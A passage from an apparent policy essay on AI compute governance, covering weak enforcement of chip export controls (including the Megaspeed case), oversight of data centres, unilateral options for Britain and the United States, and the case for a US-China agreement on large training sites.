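Enforcement of export controls has been poor. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. His main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When NVIDIA audited the company in late 2025, it could find only about 86,000. NVIDIA later said it had found substantially all the rest at other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

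Another case shows how oversight of data centres could help enforce export licences. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. An official who compared the order with the company's power supply would have wanted to know where the servers were going. Governments that register large sites could make that comparison routinely, so site approval and export licences would each make the other harder to evade.

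The November rule also depends on what the supplier knows. A chip maker that sells to a small cloud company may not know who the cloud company's customers will be in two years, and a dishonest chip maker can avoid asking. Requiring licences for a whole country reduces this problem but affects every legitimate buyer there. BIS's conditions concern nationality and diversion, so an American company could use a licensed foreign site to train a very dangerous model without breaking either rule.

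### What one country could do alone

A small or medium-sized country can refuse data centres on its own land and learn a lot about the ones it accepts, but it probably can't slow the leading developers. If Britain imposed a year-long safety review, most of the affected projects could go to Norway or the Gulf, and the main effect on AI would be to change where the data centres are built. Britain would have more influence if it acted with the other countries where companies might build.

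The United States could do much more. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that the country had about three quarters of the computing power of known AI supercomputers, compared with about 15% for China. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's total, but the US lead was large. Washington could review new sites at home, impose obligations on American developers wherever they train, and deny chips to foreign sites that lack similar safeguards. Together, these measures would cover most frontier companies and most of the places they might move to.

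Allies could object, as they did to the diffusion rule, and a country cut off from NVIDIA could turn to Huawei. American pressure would work best if the same safety conditions applied to American companies and didn't reserve the best chips for them.

It still wouldn't reach China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up there. If these were H100s, a tenth of them working together could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days, according to the conversion from power to compute given earlier. Chinese developers also have domestic chips and some H200s bought legally, and their training methods improve every year. American controls can delay them, and perhaps keep the largest projects out of their reach for a time, but can't ensure that nobody in China trains a model above a given level of danger.

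Whether the United States needs an agreement with China therefore depends on what it wants to achieve. Without China's help, it can require testing, protect models from theft and find out what American developers are doing. A lasting limit on how capable AI becomes would need China's agreement, because American companies would otherwise be giving up a lead with no assurance that Chinese ones would stop. The agreement would have to cover chips made in China as well as imported ones, and both countries would need to declare their large sites and accept some way of checking them. Beijing could probably impose the limits at home more easily than Washington could, given its control over sites and chips, but convincing Washington that it had done so would be much harder.

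The January rule sets a very small precedent for such an exchange by letting Chinese buyers get better chips if they identify their customers and limit remote access. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States allowed the sales, so the deal hasn't led to much trade. A better offer might get American inspectors into a few Chinese data centres, but China would want access to American ones in return. The offer will also be worth less to China as Huawei's chips improve.
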